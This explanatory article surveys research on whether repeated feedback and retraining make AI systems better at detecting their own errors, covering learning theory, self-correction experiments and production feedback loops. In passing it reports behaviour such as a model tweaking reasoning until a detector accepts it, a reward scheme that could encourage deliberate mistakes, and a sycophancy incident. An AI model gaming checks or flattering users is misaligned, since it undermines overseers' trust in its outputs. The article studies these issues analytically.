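# Can repeated feedback and retraining teach AI systems to catch their own mistakes?

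## What error detection is and how a feedback loop is meant to improve it

Error detection means judging whether an AI system's output is wrong. The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, or an action such as issuing a refund. Most recent research concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and now answer questions, write software and operate other programs. These models make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, and their users can rarely check everything. If doubtful outputs were reliably flagged, users would know which ones to check.

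Many developers expect a system's ability to detect its own errors to improve with use. People correct the system, the developer retrains it on the corrections, and people then correct the new version. Engineers often call this loop a data flywheel. It can reduce the number of mistakes a system makes without making the system better at noticing the ones that remain.

### Avoiding, detecting and correcting errors

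The generator is the model that produces an output, and the detector is whatever judges whether that output is wrong. When one model does both, researchers call it self-verification. Correction, which means replacing the wrong output with a right one, is a separate ability from detection.

Early work tended to treat detection and correction as a single skill. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) separated them and found that language models of that time struggled to find mistakes in a chain of reasoning, even objective and unambiguous ones, but could correct them when told where they were. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 grade-school word problems to three older models and showed each model its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors and, when the prompt asked it to check and fix the work, corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected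 29%.

Haiku's result makes sense because the correction prompt asked the model to rework the whole problem, and a fresh attempt can reach the right answer even if the model never identified the old one as wrong. The study is small, and its detection test used only wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high correction rate as proof of error detection.

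Self-verification rests on the hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed attempts to exploit this gap and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improved its answers on general tasks. Results were better when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when developers had trained the model on a large scale to correct itself.

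*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence for a gap. Experts graded each step of olympiad-level proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is a low bar, though, because a model could match the share it had written correctly just by approving every step.

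### Forms of detector

The simplest detector is a prompt that asks the generator whether its answer is correct. One weakness of this method is that models can fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the errors come from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports this failure in most of the models it tested. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text often led the models to correct it, so they had the ability but did not use it without that cue.

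A model can also state its confidence in an answer, as a number or a word such as "low", and the developer can have a person review every answer below some threshold. This detects errors only to the extent that low confidence coincides with wrong answers.

A critic is a detector that describes in words what is wrong, so a reviewer can check its explanation. It may be a separate model. A classifier returns only a label or a score. Process reward models, for example, are classifiers that score each step of a piece of reasoning, and a threshold then turns the score into a verdict. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, a small classifier trained on mistakes from other kinds of task found errors better than a large model that was only prompted.

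Pandit and colleagues compared 29 critics and process reward models on the 1,860 steps their experts had graded, of which 780 were wrong. The weaker detectors marked nearly every step correct. One process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older benchmark but 37.3 on this one. A detector's score measures how well it finds the errors in that test, so it may not hold once retraining starts to change the errors.

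### One round of the loop

A round is one pass of the loop. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Airbnb's customer support in detail.

1. **Release.** The system retrieves help documents and drafts two replies to a customer's message for a human support worker.
2. **Collect.** The company logs the drafts and what became of them. The pilot involved 40 workers and more than 5,000 cases. Logs like these are on-policy data, meaning examples that the current version of the system produced, and they contain the mistakes that version actually makes.
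3. **Label.** The worker marks which draft is better, whether they used it and why, whether the documents were relevant, and what knowledge was missing.
4. **Review the labels.** A human expert and a language model compare the worker's marks with what the worker really sent. A filter then discards doubtful examples, 34.5% of them in the case of the model that writes replies.
5. **Retrain.** The developers update the models for search, ranking and writing.
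6. **Test on held-out cases.** These are cases that the developers keep out of training. Airbnb split its data by time, training on 90% and testing on the remaining 10%.
7. **Release again.**

The new loop cut the time needed to update the models from three months under the old labelling process to weeks. The correctness score of the replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Retraining on labels from the old process raised it only to 0.868, so the live labels account for somewhat less than half of the gain. These results don't measure whether the system can detect its own mistakes, because support workers found the faults and the retraining improved the search and the writing.

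The same round of feedback and retraining can improve a detector, but the labels must show whether the detector's verdicts were right. If people review only the outputs it flagged, they can correct its false alarms, which are correct outputs it flagged as wrong. Missed errors, which are wrong outputs it passed, enter the training data only if people also review outputs it didn't flag.

Developers differ in when they start a round of retraining and what they check before release. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes a risk-management system for online commerce that starts retraining automatically when a seven-day average of its main health indicator falls 5% below its level after the last update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for ChatGPT updates as fixed test sets, hands-on sessions with internal experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number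 of users. Repeating old tests also guards against forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data.

A feedback loop trains a model to do whatever its labels reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production cycle that uses millions of user conversations, and targeted feedback from reviewers after each version, mainly to make the model more engaging. Such a loop can work very well for years without teaching the model anything about error.

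### Kinds of feedback

An outside label is a judgment of whether an output is correct, made by a source other than the system. These sources differ in cost, speed and reliability. Later sections cover how well a detector can work without outside labels.

An expert can grade an output directly, but this is slow. Labeling *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step. A correction provides more information than a verdict because it includes the right answer as well as showing that the first one was wrong. But some corrections only change the style, so a developer who counts every edit as an error will train the detector on mislabeled examples.

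Tests are much cheaper because a program can compare an answer with an answer key, or run a piece of code and see whether it behaves as it should. But the resulting labels can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checking and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the checker had most often rejected them because it mishandled language, formatting or notation. Software tests make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs. Answer keys also contain mistakes. In HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

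A real outcome, such as whether a payment turned out to be fraudulent, comes closest to what the developer cares about, but it may arrive weeks later and for only some cases.

User reactions are plentiful. Some are explicit, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the suggestion box that *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes for an assistant named NVInfo AI. Others are implicit feedback, where developers infer quality from what users do next, such as rephrasing a question. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Silence is much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because users don't report errors they haven't noticed.

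### What a round changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Strictly speaking, retraining means changing those weights, which developers do in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the weights to make such outputs more likely. For a detector, the input is a question with an answer, and the desired output is the correct verdict on that answer.

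In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. An error detector can be rewarded for agreeing with a label, so if the label is wrong, training rewards the wrong verdict.

A model's weights usually stay fixed between retrainings. *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article for general readers, points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. When a system seems to remember something, it is typically retrieving notes from a separate database. Many feedback loops change only this database or the written instructions the model receives with each task.

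A feedback loop can improve performance even without retraining. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) stored verdicts on its past attempts and later corrections in an external memory, while its weights stayed fixed. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version with a fixed document store. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most deployed agents rely on external stores because people can inspect them and delete entries, which is hard to do with weights.

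The term "retraining" can mislead because it doesn't always mean changing a model's weights. The "retraining loop" in OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide for developers, compares three ways of improving the prompt. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between model optimization, which updates the parameters (the weights), and inference refinement, which improves the answers without changing the weights. This difference matters for error detection because new weights affect every later judgement, for better or worse, whereas a note about a past error helps only when the system retrieves it for a similar case.

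### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real errors it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Either one alone is easy to inflate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall and one that flags only the most blatant mistake has perfect precision.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall, since people need only check the flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tests an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers went through its 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Nobody knew how many mistakes the papers contained in total, so to measure recall the researchers inserted 90 of their own. The checker found 60% of these. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) acknowledges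 that the errors in its own test, which were written by a language model, may lean towards the kind that other language models notice. That benchmark measures recall but does not directly assess precision, so its scores alone cannot show how many false alarms there were for each error found.

Suppose a hypothetical generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Retraining then reduces the generator's errors to 20 in 1,000 but leaves the detector unchanged.

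| Illustrative figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 14 |
| Missed errors | 30 | 6 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 70 of 115 flags, 61% | 14 of 63 flags, 22% |

Precision falls sharply because errors have become rare while correct outputs, which can trigger false alarms, have become slightly more common. With recall *r*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share *e* of wrong outputs, precision equals *re* / (*re* + *f*(1 − *e*)), which shrinks as *e* does. Users are better off because the detector now misses 6 errors instead of 30, but more than three in four flags are now false, and reviewers who keep opening false alarms tend to stop opening them. A better generator can therefore make the same detector less useful. To return to 61% precision at the same recall, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about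 0.9%.

The example assumes that recall stays at 70%, which is probably too high. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models judged one another's answers. On mathematics, the same detector, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator (Llama-3.1-8B) but only 17% of those from a strong one (Qwen3-32B). Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. At 17% recall, the detector in the example would catch three or four of the 20 remaining errors. However, the study compared different models rather than successive versions of one model. Detectors also accepted correct answers from strong generators slightly more often, which would slightly reduce false alarms.

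In a feedback loop, a fall in the number of errors is weak evidence that the detector has improved, and even a change in the detector's own scores may come from changes in the generator. A fair test measures the recall and precision of both the old and new detectors on the same held-out outputs. The evidence has to show whether detection improves over successive rounds, by what measure, and who supplied the labels.

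## Mathematical results on what feedback a detector needs

Several theorems show which kinds of feedback can in principle be enough to train a detector and which usually can't. They concern idealised learners, some with unlimited time and computing power, so they don't predict how well a real detector will work.

### Detection from correct examples alone

A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether an algorithm can work out from examples if a model hallucinates. They built on E. Mark Gold's 1967 framework for studying how a learner could identify a language from sample sentences.

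A language in this framework is just a set of strings. Karbasi and colleagues interpret each language as a possible world and its strings as the statements that are true there. Detection is then a game between a detector and an adversary:

1. There is a countable collection of possible languages, meaning that one can number them *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃ and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. The adversary secretly picks one of them, *K*, as the truth. It also picks a set *G*, which stands for everything the language model outputs.
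3. At each step the adversary shows the detector one string from *K*. The order is up to the adversary, but every string in *K* must appear eventually.
4. The detector may ask, finitely many times, whether a particular string belongs to *G* or to one of the listed languages. It then guesses whether *G* lies entirely inside *K*.

The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some finite step onwards. It gets no feedback on whether its guesses are right, and it need not know when it has reached that step. The correct verdict is "hallucinates" if even one string of *G* is outside *K*. This detector therefore judges a whole system, whereas most practical detectors judge one output at a time.

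The paper illustrates the game with sets of numbers, where language *L*ᵢ contains the multiples of *i*. Suppose the truth is *L*₂, the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. The correct examples the adversary shows are weak evidence because none of them can rule out *L*₁, which contains every whole number.

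A detector does exist for this collection, although Karbasi and colleagues state that none does. The smallest multiple of *i* is *i*, so the smallest number shown so far eventually equals *i*, and the detector can then compare *G* with the right language. The mistake doesn't affect their theorems.

The first main result, Theorem 2.1, is that a hallucination detector that always succeeds exists for a countable collection of languages if and only if some algorithm can always work out which of those languages the examples come from. The proof turns each kind of algorithm into the other.

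Turning an identifier into a detector is easier than the reverse. Once the identifier has settled on the right language, the detector goes through all strings in order, looking for one that the model outputs but that is not in the language. If such a string exists, the detector finds it after finitely many steps.

For the other half, the learner keeps a list of candidate languages that contain every example so far. This eventually eliminates any candidate that lacks a true string, but never one that contains all the true strings plus some false ones. To eliminate those, the learner treats each candidate as a language model and runs the hallucination detector on it. The detector eventually flags every candidate that contains false strings, so the first candidate in the numbering that passes both tests is eventually the true language.

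Dana Angluin had already shown in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when each language has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings such that no other language in the collection contains that set and is a subset of the first language. For the multiples of *i*, the number *i* is a tell-tale. Very few collections meet this condition, so detection from correct examples alone is usually impossible.

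A simple collection that fails it, not taken from the paper, has one world in which every whole number counts as true and, for each number *n*, another world in which every number except *n* counts as true. The model outputs all the numbers. The adversary withholds 1 and shows the others until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because 1 might be false. The adversary then shows 1, withholds the smallest number it hasn't yet shown, and waits for the next report. If this goes on forever, every number eventually appears, so the model never hallucinated, yet the detector reported hallucinations infinitely often. The detector cannot determine whether a statement missing from the examples is false or just hasn't come up yet.

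Producing correct statements is easier than detecting false ones in this framework. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of languages, an algorithm that receives only correct examples can eventually produce new strings that are all correct. It may do this by limiting its output to a vanishingly small part of the true language, as Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang note in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026). A system could therefore stop making errors even though no algorithm given the same examples could confirm that it had stopped.

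### What labelled errors add

Detection becomes possible for every countable collection when the detector also receives false statements labelled as false (Theorem 2.3). In this version of the game, the adversary must eventually show every possible string, true or false, with a correct label.

For each string labelled false, the detector checks whether the model outputs it, and reports a hallucination at the first match. A match must eventually occur if the model hallucinates, because one of its false strings will appear with its label, and can never occur otherwise.

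This detector only compares the model's output with a list of known errors and learns nothing general about what errors look like. One labelled error is enough because the detector only has to decide whether the model ever hallucinates. A detector in a real product also has to find the other errors, and the theorem doesn't show that it can.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that correct examples alone are usually not enough for detection to succeed. They conclude that detection requires expert feedback, especially negative examples, which is a stronger claim than their proofs support. They leave open whether other kinds of feedback could replace explicit labels.

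The model also leaves out much of what makes real feedback difficult. It assumes that every label is correct, and the paper leaves open whether detection is still possible when some are wrong. Earlier research did consider noise in the related problem of identifying a language. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes several such models, including one by Jain that allows infinitely many inaccurate examples if they are sparse enough. Karbasi and colleagues also don't say how many labelled errors would be enough. Their game has no prompts, so it doesn't capture that an answer can be right for one question and wrong for another.

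The all-or-nothing verdict is another simplification, since one false statement among infinitely many counts as failure. Karbasi and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Panigrahi and colleagues similarly relaxed the standard for generators, though their theorems don't cover detectors. They proved that for any error rate above zero, there is a collection of languages for which a generator can reach that rate but no lower one.

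Most of these simplifications make the negative result more convincing and the positive result less reassuring, because the task is harder with messy data than with clean data.

### How many labels a detector needs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculated how many examples are enough in a setting that does include prompts. The detector reads a problem and a step-by-step solution and must approve the solution or find the first faulty step. The learner chooses from a finite set *H* of possible detectors, one of which is perfect.

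Suppose the learner receives solutions labelled right or wrong, with the first wrong step marked. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at most (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) labelled solutions, where |*H*| is the number of possible detectors. With a million possible detectors, an error rate of 5% and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 340. This number grows only with the logarithm of |*H*| because each solution labelled wrong can rule out many unsuitable detectors.

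If the learner gets only correct solutions, one random solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to |*H*|. For a million possible detectors, that term is one million, compared with about 14 in the first formula. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second learner must also meet the stricter standard of never accepting a faulty solution.

The requirement becomes logarithmic again when each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner receives all of them. Any other answer is then wrong, so the learner can construct its own wrong examples. This result suggests that the learner needs information about what is wrong, but doesn't always need a person to mark errors.

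The guarantee for the first learner holds only for solutions of the same kind as those in its training data. Using the detector can itself break this condition. If the detector flags a model's fifth step as faulty, the model may change that step slightly and retry until the detector accepts it. Balcan and colleagues point out that these new attempts no longer resemble the training data because the model is reacting to the detector.

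### Why labels must cover the system's current errors

Robotics researchers met a similar problem in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert, usually by training on recordings of what the expert did in each situation. Experts rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. Once the learner makes a mistake, it may face situations it never saw in training and make further mistakes.

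*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compared this method with a new algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Under the older method, if the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, its expected number of extra mistakes over a task of *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε. Intuitively, the learner has *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about ε, and a first mistake can cause mistakes in up to *T* later steps.

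DAgger works as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

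After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one policy in the sequence has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε plus a constant. ε is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve on the situations that arose during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows with *T* instead of *T*². With *T* = 100, ε = 0.1% and *u* = 1, the first bound allows 10 extra mistakes, while the main term of the second allows 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the entire task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second bound is then no better than the first.

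Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer, and each round added about one lap of data. More expert laps didn't improve the conventionally trained policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the conventionally trained policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert supplied the right action for those situations, and the policies learned to escape.

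These theorems are about acting, so the change from *T*² to *T* doesn't apply to a detector that judges single, unrelated outputs. Such a detector still faces the mismatch between training and use, because if it learned from an old generator's errors, it may miss the different errors of a new one. Retraining the generator is meant to change its errors, so developers need to label the new generator's outputs each time. For this reason, DeepSeekMath-V2, discussed later, kept labelling new proofs as its generator improved.

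Few products fully meet DAgger's requirements. DAgger needs an expert to label every situation in the collected data, including those where nothing seemed wrong, whereas users mostly report the errors they notice. The guarantee also covers only the best policy in the sequence, so some rounds may still make the policy worse.

### The generation-verification gap and repeated self-improvement

Because expert labels are expensive, many researchers have tried letting a model label its own output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal definition of the generation-verification gap to measure how much a model can gain this way. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers from a generator *f*, for example the share that is correct. A verifier *g* scores each answer, and a filter keeps or favours the high-scoring ones. The gap is the difference the filter makes:

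gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The developer then trains the model on the filtered answers, and the model's quality rises by at least the gap minus whatever the training fails to reproduce.

Suppose a generator gets a question right in 60% of its attempts, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier keeps 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 77%, a gap of 17 percentage points. If the generator improves to 95% and the verifier stays the same, filtering raises accuracy only to 97.7%, and the gap shrinks to less than 3 points. The verifier's recall, meaning the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 60% in both cases, so a shrinking gap doesn't prove that detection has become worse.

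For this reason, Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, it rises from 43% to 54%. They found that for some verification methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to pre-train the model.

They also ran the loop repeatedly with four models of the Qwen-1.5 family, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for small and large models. When the model gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the gap disappeared after one round. Part of the two smaller models' early gain in accuracy came only from learning the required answer format.

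The range of answers narrowed as well. The models became more likely to get at least one of a few attempts right, but less likely to do so when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and so converged on wrong ones for some questions. The models were base models from early 2024, and newer ones may start with a larger gap. Still, the loop adds no outside information, so there is little reason to expect the improvement to continue indefinitely.

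Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) modeled this pattern with equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They assume that training improves both the generator and the verifier, that the generator improves faster, and that both improve faster when the gap between them is larger. Under these assumptions, the gap shrinks exponentially and both abilities level off. For a given starting verifier, a larger initial gap gives a better final generator. In a version of the model with a limited amount of outside data for verification, the timing of the data made little difference.

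The curves fit the experiments well, but Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the observed behaviour rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. They also measure ability by how certain the model is of its answers, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-labelled rounds with rounds that used an answer key, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

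| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-labelled round | 40.7% |
| Three self-labelled rounds, best result | 44.1% |
| One round with the answer key | 46.6% |
| One or two self-labelled rounds, then one with the answer key | about 53% |

To reduce noise, the model judged each answer several times, and the researchers kept only answers on which enough of its verdicts agreed. The result depended on the threshold for agreement, and with a less favourable one the third round ended at 40.4%. The model also got better at judging its own answers after one round of training on its own labels, at least on the training puzzles, so detection can improve to some extent without outside labels. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, criticised and revised its answers over several turns and reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with the answer key.

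Factual questions have produced more disagreement. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point on trivia and argued that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap appeared when a model had seen a fact only a few times and usually closed with more training. The two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues asked models to judge answers supplied to them. Both measures could also show little gap on trivia that a model has seen very rarely or very often.

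Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and retrained the models on the new versions. The models stopped giving the old answers but, when asked, still accepted them as correct, along with the new ones. This is what one would expect if detection depends on labelled errors, since nothing in the new training data had marked the old answers as wrong.

### A floor from errors that nobody labels

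Even a loop with accurate outside labels has a limit if some errors never receive one. A simple calculation illustrates this. Take all the errors that a detector misses at the start, and suppose that a share *u* of them never gets a label because nobody notices them. Each round of retraining teaches the detector to catch a fraction *r* of the rest. After one round, (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) of the labelled kind remain, and each further round multiplies that amount by 1 − *r* again. The unlabelled share stays the same. After *k* rounds, the share of the original missed errors that the detector still misses is

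*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)ᵏ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches *u* but never falls below it. With *u* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.5, the figures are:

| Rounds (illustration) | Labelled errors still missed | All errors still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 48% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

A developer who counts only reported errors sees the middle column. After five rounds, the detector appears to have solved 97% of the problem but has solved 68%. Faster learning, with *r* raised from 0.5 to 0.8, lowers the five-round total only from 32% to 30%. Reducing the unnoticed share from 0.3 to 0.1 instead lowers it to 13%.

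The illustration assumes that a detector learns nothing about unlabelled errors from labelled ones. Real models generalise, so the floor probably would not stay fixed. If each round also removed 5% of the unlabelled errors, 25% of the original errors would remain after five rounds, and the total would keep falling slowly. How much a detector generalises probably depends on how similar the labelled and unlabelled errors are, and errors that people overlook may differ systematically from those they report.

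Unnoticed errors can also make the detector worse. If a developer labels every answer that draws no complaint as correct, retraining rewards the detector for passing unnoticed errors. The same can happen when a model labels its own output. Qi and colleagues warn that a small model's wrong verdicts can contaminate its training data. Later sections cover experiments in which self-grading led to a measured decline.

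The direct way to reduce *u* is to have experts check a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed. Suppose they check 1% and recognise every error they see. A type of error that occurs 100 times among the passed outputs in a round has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, while one that occurs 10 times has about a 10% chance. Random checks therefore find common types of error quickly but can leave rare ones unlabelled for many rounds.

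## Experiments that train a model to check its answers against an answer key

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can label every solution a model writes as right or wrong, including wrong ones that no user would notice. Researchers have therefore used such problems, and programming tasks that come with tests, to study whether training can make a model better at checking its own work. The answer key is usually available only during training, so the model has to find its errors without it when researchers test it afterward.

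### Asking a model to check itself

The easiest approach needs no training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again in light of the review, with up to two reviews per question. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to stop it as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure both with and without the answer key deciding when to stop.

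| Share of answers correct | First answer | After two self-reviews | When the answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column provides little evidence about self-correction because the common-sense questions are multiple choice, and even random guessing improves if someone with the key keeps allowing another try. The key also prevents a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones on the mathematics problems more often than it corrected wrong answers. Rewording the request didn't help much. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% on the mathematics problems and fell to 90% or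 91% with each of three prompts.

A little arithmetic shows why strong models have so much to lose. Suppose a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the review spoils a share *b* of the right answers and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

which is positive only if *f*/*b* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that starts at 50% gains as long as it fixes at a higher rate than it spoils. GPT-4, starting at 95.5%, would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

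Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons that ignore the extra computation a model uses to review its work. The same computation could be used to answer the question several times and take a majority vote. They tested a method in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, and it reached 83.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems using nine responses. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

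The survey by Kamoi and colleagues found similar flaws across the field, including studies that gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a better one for the revision. It concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, except in tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as combining four numbers to make 24. The survey recommended measuring error detection directly instead of only scoring the revised answers. Studies of the first two training methods below mostly didn't do this.

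### Training the second attempt

RISE, a method that Qu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 in *Recursive Introspection*, trains a model on its own failed attempts followed by better ones. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model on example conversations from a stronger one, so that it learns the format. The researchers could skip this step with more capable models.
2. Let the model attempt each training problem several times in a row. After each attempt, a fixed message tells it that the answer is wrong and asks it to try again.
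3. For each attempt, obtain a better one, either from a stronger model or by sampling 16 answers from the model itself and using the answer key to pick the best.
4. Train on these sequences, giving more weight to answers that score above the average for their problem.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model. Each round of training restarts from the base model and uses all the data collected so far.

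After two rounds of RISE training with a stronger model as teacher, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters solved 37.3% of grade-school problems on its first attempt. When it made five attempts in sequence and took a vote among them, it solved 55.0%. Most of this gain came from having five answers to vote on, because five independent first attempts reached 51.0% with the same kind of vote. On harder competition problems, sequential and independent attempts both reached 10.4%. RISE did better with Mistral-7B, which solved 18.4% of the competition problems with sequential attempts and 9.5% with independent ones.

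The version without a teacher was weaker. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters improved from 65.6% to 73.8% over five sequential attempts, but a vote among five independent answers scored 80.7%. Qu and colleagues had the resources for only one round of this version and expected it to need more.

RISE doesn't train a model to detect its mistakes, because it always tells the model that its answer is wrong, even when the answer is right. With Llama 2, accuracy was 55.0% when a vote chose the final answer and 68.4% when the answer key stopped the sequence at the first right answer. So on roughly one problem in eight, the model found the right answer at some point but the vote selected a different one, an error that a reliable detector would have prevented.

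Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, let the model decide whether its first answer needed correcting, telling it before the second attempt only that there might be an error. Before they trained it, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second.

Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections made this worse, with a drop from 55.4% to 41.2%. Every training example showed a wrong answer being corrected, so the model had no examples of leaving a right answer alone. In another dataset, Kumar and colleagues paired the model's wrong answers with right ones and added cases where both attempts were right. The resulting model neither fixed wrong answers nor spoiled right ones. They also found that training on a fixed set of old mistakes made a model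 better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it had begun to make. Robots trained only on an expert's recordings similarly struggle in situations the expert never met.

Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts and has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward when its second attempt is right, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This prevents it from simply perfecting the first answer and repeating it. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, with a bonus for progress between them. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

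*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0 and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

This scheme could encourage deliberate mistakes, because a model that makes an error and then fixes it would get 3 points over both attempts, while one that is right twice would get 2. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since its accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%. Its accuracy on the second rose to 64.4%.

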